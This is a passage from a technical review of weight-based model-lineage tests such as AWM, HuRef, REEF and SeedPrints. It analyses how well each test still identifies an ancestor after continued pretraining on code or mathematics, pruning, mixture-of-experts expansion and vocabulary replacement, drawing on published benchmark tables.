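(0.585 − 0.301) / (1 − 0.301) = 0.41

to produce the measured total, and by the same formula those weights moved about 2.2 times their original length. On the other hand, weight decay may have kept the model's overall length constant, which the right-angle formula doesn't allow for. In that case the distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.585), or 0.9. The same adjustments to the Qwen-style figure give 0.12 and 0.10. So the LLaMA-style model moved somewhere between 9 and 18 times as far as the Qwen-style model.

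That gap is the experiment's most informative result about domain shift. The Qwen-style model finished with its weights nearly intact, while the LLaMA-style model's weights moved further than their own starting length. The change of subject can't explain the difference, because both models went from web pages to code. The two designs are also very similar, and Qwen's main addition is a set of constant terms in the attention layers. The most likely explanation is that the LLaMA-style model trained for longer or with a higher learning rate. SeedPrints also matched the Qwen-style models to their random starting points more easily, which hints that they had moved less during pretraining too.

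The subject matter may still have had some effect. In both designs, the code run moved the weights further than the story run, by a factor of about 2 in the Qwen-style model and 30 in the LLaMA-style one. This could be because unfamiliar text moves the weights further, or because the code runs were longer. TinyStories is a small dataset and The Stack holds terabytes of text, so a researcher who trains on as much of each as is convenient will train much longer on code. Training the same ancestor on more OpenWebText, for the same number of tokens and at the same learning rate, would have helped separate the two explanations, but the published tables don't include such a run.

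These distances also show how hard each test was. Three of the four descendants moved less than Olmo did during supervised fine-tuning, by Shiromani's measurements, so they should be easy to recognize from their weights, whatever text they were trained on. In the abstract of the conference version, Tong and colleagues warn that detection is "considerably easier" after fine-tuning and that earlier evaluations may therefore give false reassurance. By this measure, the warning applies to most of their own experiment. Only the LLaMA-style model trained on code tests detection after a large change in the weights.

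### A trained ancestor and a random start

Earlier in the same study, Tong and colleagues had matched the LLaMA-style ancestor to the untrained network it came from. Together with the code experiment, that result covers two stages of one model's training, first from random weights to a model of web text and then to a model of code.

| Stretch of training (LLaMA-style, seed 1000) | Weight cosine | ICS | SeedPrints p, hidden state | SeedPrints p, logits |
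|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start to web-text model | 0.581 | 0.188 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Web-text model to code model | 0.585 | 0.123 | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸⁷ |

Training on code changed the model about as much as its entire pretraining had, as measured by the cosine similarity of the weights. ICS fell even lower during the training on code than during pretraining. Yet SeedPrints found an overwhelming match to the trained ancestor, while it barely detected the random initialization.

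Tong and colleagues don't report the correlations behind these p-values, but the contrast is too large for sample size alone to explain. If the hidden-state test had compared just 20 dimensions on the first stretch and 205 on the second, equally strong correlations would have raised the result from 2.8 standard deviations to about 9, but the code descendant reached 17.5. Sharing more dimensions would also itself be a resemblance.

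A plausible reason is that an ancestor trained on web text, unlike a random start, has already learned to track position, copy names and handle punctuation, and a model of code can use much of that. General similarity between trained models is unlikely to explain the result, because the seed-123 control had also learned web text and then code, and it showed no match (p = 0.83).

Tong and colleagues present the result as proof that a fingerprint from initialization survives a large domain shift. However, their tables compare the code-trained model with the trained ancestor, not with the untrained seed-1000 network. Most of the signal they found must come from what the ancestor learned, since the part from the random initialization was already close to the limit of detection before the code training. It is an open question whether any trace of the initialization is still detectable after the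 code training, and comparing the untrained network with the code-trained one would answer it with little extra work.

The distinction matters little in practice to someone who wants to know where a model came from, because a developer would copy the trained model, and that is the one with the strong trace.

### Missing settings and too few models

Tong and colleagues say they trained the models with Hugging Face's Trainer, but they don't give the number of tokens or the learning rate for the continued stage. Those two numbers would explain why one model moved ten times as far as the other. They also call the story corpus "TinyStoriesV2_cleaned" in the results for the LLaMA-style models and "TinyStories" in those for the Qwen-style ones, so the runs may have differed in data as well as in length.

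Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, reprint the hidden-state results and all the scores of the older tests unchanged. Their paper gives a full training recipe, with a peak learning rate of 0.0006, a weight decay of 0.1 and 200,000 steps of 128 sequences each, but this is for a separate experiment on attention and does not supply the missing settings for the stories and code.

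*Training Leaves Traces* gives such details in only one line, which states that the further-pretrained models in its benchmark had one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.0001. Thakur and Khoury also point out that the number of independently trained models, not the number of pairs, limits how well anyone can calibrate a null distribution.

By that standard the stories-and-code experiment is very small. Each design has one ancestor and one unrelated model, so the eight rows of results come from four independent starting points. Most of the argument about older tests depends on the numbers for the LLaMA-style code descendant, which come from a single run. Tong and colleagues had already trained networks from four seeds for their other experiments, and training all four further on code would have given four descendants and twelve unrelated pairs for each design.

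Tong and colleagues write in another version of the conference abstract that older methods "degrade under distribution shifts". This is a fair description of REEF, but it only partly fits the weight cosine and ICS. Their scores fell in the LLaMA-style model but were still 0.995 and 0.976, respectively, in the Qwen-style model after the same shift.

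## Do the signals survive hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics?

In the stories-and-code experiment, only one descendant's weights changed a lot. Released models provide harder cases, because several developers have trained general-purpose models on hundreds of billions more tokens of code or mathematics. Every such model discussed below still clearly matches its ancestor on at least one test, but the match is much weaker than after ordinary fine-tuning, and some tests no longer detect it at all.

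### Ten descendants in the AWM benchmark

Zeng et al.'s benchmark for AWM includes ten models made by continued pretraining. CodeGemma is Google's code version of Gemma, and the Qwen models come from Alibaba. Llemma is a mathematics model that started from Code Llama, so its token count includes Code Llama's training. The Z-scores compare each pair with the benchmark's 90 unrelated pairs.

| Ancestor | Descendant | Further tokens | HuRef Z | REEF Z | AWM Z | AWM similarity (approx.) |
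|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama | 520 billion | 9.4 | 1.3 | 251 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 9.2 | 1.8 | 253 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llemma | 700 billion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 250 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama | 520 billion | 3.4 | 1.9 | 241 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 70B | Code Llama Python | 620 billion | 2.8 | 1.9 | 233 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2B | CodeGemma | 500 billion | 29.0 | 0.3 | 198 | 0.56 |
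| Gemma 7B | CodeGemma | 500 billion | 39.5 | 1.5 | 269 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen2 Math | 700 billion | 1.0 | 1.1 | 183 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Math | 1 trillion | 0.3 | 1.0 | 178 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 Coder | 5.5 trillion | 0.6 | 1.3 | 135 | 0.38 |

Zeng et al. give only Z-scores for these pairs. For some fine-tuned models, however, they give both the Z-score and the similarity, and the two fit a straight line:

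similarity ≈ 0.0038 + 0.002804 × Z.

The last column comes from this formula. An exact copy would have a similarity of 1 and a Z-score of about 355. The chat version of Llama 2 7B has a similarity of 0.999, but the figure is much lower for Code Llama (0.71) and Qwen2.5 Coder (0.38). Even so, Qwen2.5 Coder's similarity is about 25 times the highest AWM similarity for any unrelated pair, which was 0.015.

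A shared training recipe doesn't seem to produce a score like 0.38. The unrelated pairs can't establish this well, because they mostly come from different developers, and two Qwen models might resemble each other because Alibaba trains all its models in a similar way. But Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, ran AWM on models of different sizes from the same series, and Qwen2.5 7B scored only 0.002 with the 3B model and 0.003 with the 14B one. This control is imperfect because models of different sizes have different numbers of channels, and AWM can't match them all. A second 7B model that Alibaba had trained from another seed would be a better control.

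The token counts are approximate. For Llemma, Zhu and colleagues give 750 billion instead of 700 billion, and note that 750 billion is 37.5% of the number Meta used to train Llama 2. The scores compare each descendant with the released base model. If a developer had started from an earlier, unreleased checkpoint, some of the difference would come from the base model's own later training.

### What the other tests missed

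Zeng et al. ran four older tests on the same ten pairs. They report the AUC and the share of descendants that each test detects at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With 90 unrelated pairs, a single false alarm would exceed that rate, so a descendant counts as detected only if it scores higher than all 90.

| Method | AUC | Descendants detected |
|---|---|---|
| AWM | 1.000 | 10 of 10 |
| Weight cosine | 0.959 | 6 of 10 |
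| Standard-deviation profile | 0.896 | 3 of 10 |
| HuRef (ICS) | 0.879 | 5 of 10 |
| REEF | 0.857 | 2 of 10 |

HuRef's five detections must be the five pairs with the highest Z-scores, which are the two CodeGemma models and the three smaller descendants of Llama 2. It narrowly missed both 70B models. It also missed all three Qwen models, whose scores look much like those of unrelated models. Given HuRef's AUC of 0.879, the Qwen models can have outscored an unrelated pair only about 60–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

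The Qwen weights still carried the trace, since AWM found it easily in the same models. The matrix products that HuRef compares lose their similarity to the original faster than the individual matrices do. If four matrices each had a cosine of 0.4 with the original, their product would have a cosine of only about 0.03, which is the average HuRef score for unrelated pairs in this benchmark. Yet a cosine of 0.4 between two matrices with millions of entries would be overwhelming evidence of a relation.

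REEF's low Z-scores come instead from the wide spread of its scores for unrelated pairs. Those scores averaged about 0.45, and even an exact copy, which would score 1, would be only about two standard deviations above that average. The 70B Code Llama has a Z-score of 1.9, so its REEF similarity must be close to 1, but some unrelated pairs also scored above 0.95.

The weight cosine's four misses are harder to explain, because its average Z-score for the ten pairs was 75, far higher than HuRef's. It also missed half of the fine-tuned models in the same benchmark, even though fine-tuning hardly changes the weights, so the cause is probably in the calculation. For example, a few added tokens could shift the positions of all later weights in the flattened list. Zeng et al. don't publish the individual scores, so we can't tell which descendants it missed or why.

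### Other measurements of Code Llama

Researchers have tested Code Llama in more ways than any other model. Tong and colleagues used SeedPrints and the four older tests to compare five descendants of Llama 2 7B with their ancestor. The five include Vicuna, a chat model; WizardMath, which is fine-tuned on mathematics problems; and Meditron, which had continued pretraining on medical text.

| Descendant | Further tokens | SeedPrints p | Weight cosine | ICS | Profile | REEF |
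|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Finance | 5 million | 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Meditron | 48 billion | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Code Llama | 500 billion | 0.002 | 0.686 | 0.337 | 0.948 | 0.995 |

Code Llama's weight cosine of 0.686 means that the change to its weights was about 1.06 times as large as the original weights, if the change was at right angles to them. The centered residual score, which Thakur and Khoury calculated, was also much lower for Code Llama (0.336) than for Llama 2's chat version (0.995) or Vicuna (0.996). ICS and the centered residual score fell further than the weight cosine, as scores based on products of matrices usually do.

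AWM's similarity of about 0.71 is surprisingly high by comparison. CKA compares products of a matrix with itself, so if training had added random changes to a random matrix, the score would be roughly the square of the cosine, or 0.47. The query and key matrices may have changed less than the rest of the model, or their strongest directions, which count most in CKA, may have survived better than the weaker ones.

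The SeedPrints signal weakens the most. Its p-value corresponds to about 21 standard deviations for Vicuna and 2.9 for Code Llama. Both pass the 0.01 cutoff, but the hidden-state test's actual false-alarm rate is probably higher than 1%. If SeedPrints were the only evidence, Code Llama's descent from Llama 2 would be uncertain.

The amount of weight change doesn't explain this decline. Meditron's weights barely moved, yet its p-value is almost as weak as Code Llama's. In the stories-and-code experiment, the small LLaMA-style model moved further than Code Llama did, with a weight cosine of 0.585, and SeedPrints still matched it with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹. SeedPrints uses only the outputs for random input, and how much those change evidently depends on more than how far the weights move.

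The Meditron row has other problems. Its ICS of 0.982 is rather low if its weight cosine really rounds to 1.000, since an ICS of 0.982 for a product of four matrices would suggest a cosine of about 0.995 for each matrix. The accompanying text also lists Chinese-LLaMA-2, with 13 billion tokens, instead of Meditron. Meditron is the only model in the table between WizardMath (1.8 billion tokens) and Code Llama (500 billion), so it would be risky to use these five rows to work out when the SeedPrints signal starts to fade.

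Different groups also get different numbers for the same pair of models. Tong et al. report a REEF score of 0.995 for Code Llama, while Zeng et al.'s Z-score implies about 0.82. Zeng et al.'s Z-score for HuRef implies an ICS of about 0.23 instead of 0.337. Small differences in set-up, such as which texts or tokens were used, might explain these gaps.

An unrelated model can score surprisingly high on ICS. Chen and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with DeepSeek-LLM 7B, which was trained independently, and got an ICS of 0.385 with HuRef and 0.956 on the standard-deviation profile. Both are higher than Tong and colleagues' scores for Code Llama, which does descend from Llama 2. AWM gave the DeepSeek pair 0.008, so the two models almost certainly don't share weights. The pair's HuRef score was also an outlier, since the next highest among the 27 unrelated pairs was 0.087. Still, someone who had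 only Code Llama's ICS and this one control would conclude that DeepSeek's model was the closer relative.

### Matching neurons one by one

The strongest evidence about Code Llama and Llemma comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. Twelve are fine-tuned or further trained versions of Llama 2. The models form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. Because the unrelated models all share this architecture, they are better controls than those in the AWM benchmark.

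Their main test of the weights asks whether the neurons are still in the same order:

1. In each layer, take the "up" matrix, which feeds the feed-forward neurons. It has 11,008 rows, one for each neuron.
2. Calculate the cosine between every row in one model and every row in the other, and pair the rows one to one so that the total is as high as possible.
3. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between each neuron's position and its partner's position.
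4. Convert the correlation into a p-value for that layer.
5. Combine the p-values from all 32 layers using Fisher's method.

The rank correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where d is the difference between the positions of two paired neurons and h is the number of neurons. If every neuron pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely and r is close to zero. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies by −2. For unrelated models, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 64 degrees of freedom, two for each layer.

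A second test pairs the neurons by their activity on random token sequences instead of by their weights. A third measures the distance between the two models' weights and compares it with 99 reshuffled copies, so its p-value can't go below 0.01.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | Weight distance, p | Neuron weights, p | Neuron activity, p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
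| Orca 2 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Original Llama | No | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 1.1 | No | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Code Llama and Llemma had p-values of about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest the computer could store, just as the lightly fine-tuned models did. On the two neuron tests, all 69 related pairs had this p-value, while the p-values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version designed to work even if someone has reshuffled the neurons. It pairs the neurons twice, using their activity at two different points in the layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version also gave the smallest possible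 p-value for every related pair.

The test is so sensitive that these p-values can't distinguish a strong trace from a fairly weak one, so they don't show that Code Llama is as similar to Llama 2 as Vicuna is. With 11,008 neurons, r varies by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.0095. A correlation of 0.07 in every layer would push the combined p-value below the floor, and that could happen if just 7% of the neurons paired with their true counterparts and the rest paired at random.

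According to Zhu and colleagues, previous researchers found that related models are sometimes farther apart than unrelated ones, and concluded that distance is unreliable. The weight-distance result helps explain this finding. A model like Code Llama has moved so far that its raw distance from Llama 2 can look unremarkable. But it is still closer to Llama 2 than to a copy of Llama 2 with its neurons reordered, and this comparison is enough to reveal the relation.

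None of these tests shows that Llemma came from Llama 2 by way of Code Llama. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing such family trees to future work.

### A spectral test of the Qwen models

HuRef missed the Qwen models, which are the most heavily retrained in the AWM benchmark, so a second method that can link them to their ancestor would be useful. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate that uses the singular values of the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each feed-forward neuron responds.

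For each layer, they take the 128 largest singular values, scale them to add up to one, and calculate

f = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

where sᵢ are the scaled values. This is roughly the number of directions that the matrix uses. Four equal values give f = 4, while values of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give f = 1.18. They then divide the layers into eight groups by depth, average f within each group, and compare two models by the squared correlation between their eight averages.

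Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.973 with its Coder version and 0.986 with its Math version, while the highest score among 14 unrelated pairs was 0.229. This is weaker evidence than AWM's, although the match looks clearer. In a larger set of 90 unrelated pairs, four scored above 0.9 when He and colleagues used 64 singular values. With 128, the setting used for the Qwen scores, the method detected only 43% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

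The score is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5 7B's instruction-tuned version to eight bits produced a copy that scored only 0.911 with the original. It's implausible that rounding changed the model more than training on 5.5 trillion tokens of code did. The eight averages may also reflect how Alibaba designs and trains its models, and He and colleagues have no independently trained Qwen model of the same size to rule this out. Chen and colleagues found a standard-deviation profile correlation of 0.944 between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, although AWM found almost no match between the two models' weights.

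He et al. also ran an adapted version of HuRef on their 29 original pairs, including the Qwen Coder and Math models, and it separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly. This conflicts with Zeng et al.'s results for the same two models. Perfect separation is easier with only 14 unrelated pairs, but two descendants that looked like unrelated models would be unlikely to outscore all 14. The adaptation probably preserved something that the version in the AWM benchmark lost, so HuRef's failure on the Qwen models may be due as much to that implementation as to the method.

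### Do more tokens mean a weaker trace?

In the AWM benchmark, models that were further trained on more tokens tend to have lower AWM Z-scores (rank correlation −0.64). This correlation comes entirely from the three Qwen models, which have the three lowest scores and most of the highest token counts. Among the other seven models, the correlation is zero.

Several comparisons show that something besides the number of tokens matters:

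- Both CodeGemma models had 500 billion tokens, but the 2B version has an AWM similarity of 0.56 and the 7B version 0.76.
- Llemma and Qwen2 Math both had 700 billion, and their scores are 0.71 and 0.52.
- Qwen2.5 Coder had 5.5 times as many tokens as Qwen2.5 Math, but its score is only about a quarter lower.
- Llemma had about 180 billion more tokens than Code Llama, most of them after a switch from code to mathematics, and scores almost exactly the same.

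Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. The larger Gemma model kept more of its ancestor than the smaller one did, but the 70B Code Llama kept slightly less than the 7B version. The learning rate could explain it, as Alibaba may have used a higher one than Meta or Google did. The benchmark doesn't include the training settings, so it can't separate their effect from the effect of the tokens.

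The ten models also come from only about seven separate long training runs, because Llemma shares most of its training with Code Llama, and the Python versions probably do too. Seven of the ten have about seven billion weights, and all the ancestors come from Meta, Google or Alibaba. Even if all ten cases were independent, detecting ten out of ten would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

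## Which training stages weaken the signal, and is the new subject matter to blame?

The ten continued-pretraining pairs are part of a larger benchmark by Zeng et al., which also includes ten pairs for each of five other ways to modify a model. Zeng et al. compared all 60 pairs with the same 90 unrelated pairs, so the scores are comparable across stages. An exact copy would have a Z-score of about 355 on AWM and 44.6 on HuRef.

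| Stage | AWM, mean Z | AWM, range | HuRef, mean Z | HuRef, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 355 | 355 to 355 | 44.6 | 44.5 to 44.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 354 | 343 to 355 | 43.7 | 43.1 to 44.5 |
| Multimodal extension | 335 | 290 to 355 | 36.2 | 21.6 to 44.3 |
| Expansion into a mixture of experts | 288 | 150 to 332 | 20.8 | 4.0 to 42.5 |
| Pruning | 267 | 12 to 344 | 13.2 | 0.3 to 28.3 |
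| Continued pretraining | 219 | 135 to 269 | 10.3 | 0.3 to 39.5 |

AWM and HuRef rank the training stages in the same order. After continued pretraining, the average AWM score is 62% of the score for an exact copy, while the average HuRef score is only 23%, because HuRef compares products of matrices.

Small weight changes explain the top of the table. In Shiromani's measurements, reinforcement learning, which nudges a model towards outputs that earn a high reward, moved the weights by about 0.001 of their length, and supervised fine-tuning moved them by about 0.15. Multimodal extension, which attaches an image or audio encoder and trains the language model to use its output, can move the weights just as little. The LLaVA models, which add images to Llama 2, score 355. The vision versions of Qwen2.5 score 290 and 298, probably because Alibaba trained them for much longer.

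Expanding a model into a mixture of experts turns each feed-forward layer into several parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few of them for each token. AWM doesn't use the feed-forward matrices, so the expansion itself should barely affect its score. Six such models built from Llama 2 7B score 326 to 332, but one built from MiniCPM scores 150, lower than nine of the ten continued-pretraining pairs. Zhang and Goldstein describe this kind of expansion as continued pretraining of a larger model that starts from a smaller one's weights. The extra training probably caused the low scores.

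Pruning deletes layers, channels or neurons, and developers usually retrain what is left. Eight of the ten pruned models have AWM scores between 297 and 344, but Meta's two small Llama 3 models pull the mean down, with 106 for the 3B version and 12 for the 1B version. The 1B model's score is the lowest in the benchmark and corresponds to a similarity of about 0.04, compared with at most 0.015 for unrelated pairs. MDIR detects the 1B model's ancestry easily. Zhang and Goldstein report a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ between Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their method suggests which 16 of the 32 layers Meta kept: the first six, then every third layer, and the last two.

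So the amount of training in a stage is a better guide to how much the signal weakens than the stage's name. Another benchmark reverses part of the AWM ranking. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) combined four kinds of weight comparison into an estimated probability of descent. The lowest value was 0.980 among models with continued pretraining, and 0.943 among the official chat versions that developers made from their own base models. No unrelated pair scored above 0.66. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the exact probabilities are not well calibrated, and the benchmark has only 13 descendants, so this is weak evidence against the AWM ranking. The result suggests, though, that a large developer's fine-tuning can change a model more than a hobbyist's.

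### Tokens, learning rate, weight decay and corpus

Four aspects of continued pretraining could each weaken the trace: the number of tokens, the learning rate, weight decay, and the difference between the old and new text. All four vary at once in the released models.

Tokens, learning rate and weight decay act largely through S, the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. Weight decay leaves roughly e^(−λS) of the ancestor's original contribution, where λ is the decay setting, and S also limits how far the steps can move the weights. The number of tokens matters only because it affects the number of steps. In the earlier example of 500 billion tokens at four million per step, S is 20.6 and 13% of the original contribution is left. With the same text and learning rate but 16 million tokens per step, S is 5.2 and 60% is left. (Developers often raise the learning rate when they use larger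 batches, so the real gap would be smaller.) This dependence on batch size may be one reason token counts predict the AWM scores so poorly.

Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, found that S also helps to predict a model's loss. They trained models with between 106 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text, then switched to another corpus. They compared the loss after the switch with the loss the model would have had if it had stayed on web text, and described the difference as

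ΔL = B × (1 − (1 + E × S)^(−β)),

where B, E and β are constants that they fitted to the data. The curve was the same wherever in pretraining they made the switch. Legal text, which is further from ordinary web pages, gave a steeper curve than a corpus of general knowledge, and mixing some of the old text back in made it shallower.

The corpus therefore affects predictions separately from the learning rate. But loss is a poor measure of how far the weights have moved. After training on code, the Qwen-style model in the stories-and-code experiment processed REEF's English questions very differently, even though its weights had barely changed.

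Evidence on the learning rate alone has the same limitation. *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules for continued training, compared constant rates of 0.0000375 and 0.000112 without mixing in any of the old data, and reported much less forgetting at the lower rate. We would expect this if lower rates keep a model closer to its ancestor, but a model can forget a skill without its weights changing much.

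Weight decay is harder to isolate because it also shortens the weights, which makes later steps larger relative to them. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) describes a training procedure that holds the length of the weights fixed, so the relative size of each step follows the learning-rate schedule directly. Training stayed stable when the researchers restarted a 150-million-parameter model from a checkpoint and raised the learning rate again, so the method could be used in a controlled study of continued pretraining.

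### Equal training on different subjects

*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to changing the subject matter while keeping the training the same. It starts from the same checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2 and continues training on mathematics, instructions, source code or general web text. Most runs on the 1B and 7B models used 20 billion tokens. The learning rate started at its final value from pretraining and fell to zero.

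In models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, training on mathematics, instructions and web text changed the weights by very similar amounts. This is the best available evidence that an unfamiliar subject does not by itself change the weights much more than a familiar one. The comparison doesn't include code.

A plausible explanation is that AdamW divides its updates by a running estimate of gradient size. Unfamiliar text produces larger errors and so larger gradients, but if every gradient doubles, the estimate soon doubles too, and the steps return to their old length. The subject matter could still affect how far the weights move in total, because steps add up when they keep pointing the same way and cancel when their directions conflict.

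The subject did affect which weights changed. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which computes separately what to draw from other tokens. In a model pretrained on four trillion tokens, some heads changed a lot on every corpus, while others changed mainly on mathematics or mainly on web text. Among the feed-forward layers, the later ones changed most regardless of the subject.

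Borodin and colleagues also found that the singular vectors, the directions along which a matrix stretches its input, rotated more during training on mathematics and instructions than on web text. A test such as AWM, which compares the query and key matrices, might therefore lose slightly more of its signal after a change of subject, even when the weights have moved the same distance. The singular values hardly changed, and restoring the old ones made no difference to the model's quality, so a spectral fingerprint should stay almost the same.

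Much of the change was also unnecessary for learning the new subject. Borodin and colleagues could return up to 60% of the attention heads to their earlier weights without a significant loss of quality. In the 7B model, returning about 15% of the heads improved the mathematics score by up to 4%.

However, twenty billion tokens is only 0.5% of the four trillion used to train the ancestor, and the learning rate was never raised again in these runs. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to pretrain Llama 2. Small differences between subjects could add up over such a long run.

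The table shows what the main comparisons hold fixed.

| Comparison | Same starting weights? | Equal tokens? | Same learning rate? | Different corpora? | Measures weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and code, Tong and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| CodeGemma 2B and 7B | No | Yes | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Two seeds and two corpora, Zhang and Goldstein | Yes, within each seed | No | Same peak | Yes | Yes |
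| Web text to other corpora, Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, loss only |
| Several subjects, Borodin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no lineage test |

None of these comparisons varies weight decay on its own. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) describes a suitable design for a 70-million-parameter model, with three learning rates at a fixed decay and a separate run with higher decay. However, it tracks only the overall scale of the weights, which can't be used to determine whether they still resemble an ancestor's.

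A crossed experiment would settle most of this for small models. Researchers could train one ancestor from each of three seeds, then continue each on web text, children's stories, mathematics and code, with the same number of tokens and the same batch size. Testing each combination at two learning rates, with and without weight decay, would take 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 runs. Each descendant could be compared with its true ancestor and with two unrelated models of the same design. The runs on more web text would show how much of the trace disappears without a change of subject, and any further weakening in the code runs would be the effect of the subject. Repeating some runs with a different data order would show how much the scores vary by chance.

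Most of the computing would go into training the models, since AWM compares a pair in less than 30 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Some suitable models may already exist. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) compares training on pure mathematics or code with training on mixtures that include general text, using two small models and five seeds, but it reports only the models' loss.

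On present evidence, the new subject matter is probably not the main reason heavily retrained models look so different from their ancestors. The learning rate and the number of steps more directly affect how far the weights move. I expect an experiment that varied subject matter and training settings independently to find that code weakens the signal somewhat more than familiar text does, because unfamiliar text changes which directions the weights move in, but nobody has measured how much.

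### A model that had to relearn its vocabulary

Replacing a model's vocabulary is in one way a more drastic change than a new subject, because it removes the numbers that some tests examine first. Zhang and Goldstein did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses a single embedding table both to read tokens and to predict them. The original table had space for 151,936 tokens. They replaced it with a table of zeros for the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, with space for 50,304.

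The retraining used 12.05 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate started at 0.0001, with no warm-up, and fell to zero along a quadratic curve. MDIR was used at intervals to compare the new table with the discarded one.

| Tokens (billions) | Trace (maximum 896) | p-value | Channels in their old position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 94.5 | Not significant | 110 |
| 3.28 | 179.6 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰ | 828 |
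| 4.82 | 254.6 | 10⁻¹¹⁸¹³ | 896 |
| 6.55 | 296.1 | 10⁻¹⁶⁷⁹⁹ | 896 |
| 8.19 | 316.8 | 10⁻¹⁹⁵³³ | 896 |
| 9.83 | 324.3 | 10⁻²⁰⁵⁸⁴ | 896 |
| 12.05 | 325.9 | 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶ | 896 |

The old layout came back because the inherited layers still depended on it. For example, the last layer of a two-channel model might produce the activity (1, 0) when a digit should come next and (0, 1) when a letter should. The model scores each token by multiplying its row in the table by this activity and adding up the results. To make digits likely in the right places, training has to raise the first number in their rows, because raising the second would make digits likely where letters belong.

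The same constraint applies to input tokens. The early layers take particular information from particular channels, so a new row in the embedding table is useful only if it puts the information there. A network trained from scratch could use any channel order, because its layers and table would be learned together. Here, a different order would have required matching changes in every inherited layer, while keeping the old order required changes only in the table.

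The learning rate was also low enough to leave those layers mostly intact. If Zhang and Goldstein used the same batch size as in their two-seed experiment, and a typical weight decay of 0.1, about 90% of the inherited layers' original contribution would have remained.

The new table matches the old one only loosely. Each channel matches its old position better than any other, but the final trace is 36% of the maximum. The trace may have stopped rising because the learning rate had become very small. A quadratic schedule would have reduced the rate to about 3% of its starting value by 9.83 billion tokens.

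A test that starts from the embeddings can therefore miss a true descendant early in retraining and find it easily a few billion tokens later. Comparing the attention matrices directly would presumably have revealed the relation at 1.64 billion tokens, because those matrices kept their original weights.

### Several stages in a row

Most released models go through more than one stage. If each change is at right angles to the weights before it and to the earlier changes, the cosines multiply:

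cos(ancestor, final model) = cos(ancestor, middle model) × cos(middle model, final model).

Code Llama has a cosine of 0.686 with Llama 2. If Code Llama were fine-tuned and the new version had a cosine of 0.99 with the old one, its cosine with Llama 2would fall to 0.679. The heaviest training stage largely determines the final cosine, and even a long series of light stages lowers it only a little.

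Successive versions of models in the AWM benchmark fit this. The benchmark includes three mixture-of-experts models built from Llama 2 both with and without fine-tuning, and their AWM and HuRef scores are the same to two decimals either way. It also includes three versions of Sheared LLaMA, a pruned form of Llama 2, which the model names suggest were taken after pruning, retraining and fine-tuning. The AWM Z-scores at these stages are 328.8, 312.8 and 312.4 for the 2.7B model, and 317.8, 297.5 and 297.5 for the 1.3B model.

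*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much steeper decline over four generations of small image classifiers. Its score combines the difference between two models' weights with their responses to test inputs. The score peaked at 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.20.

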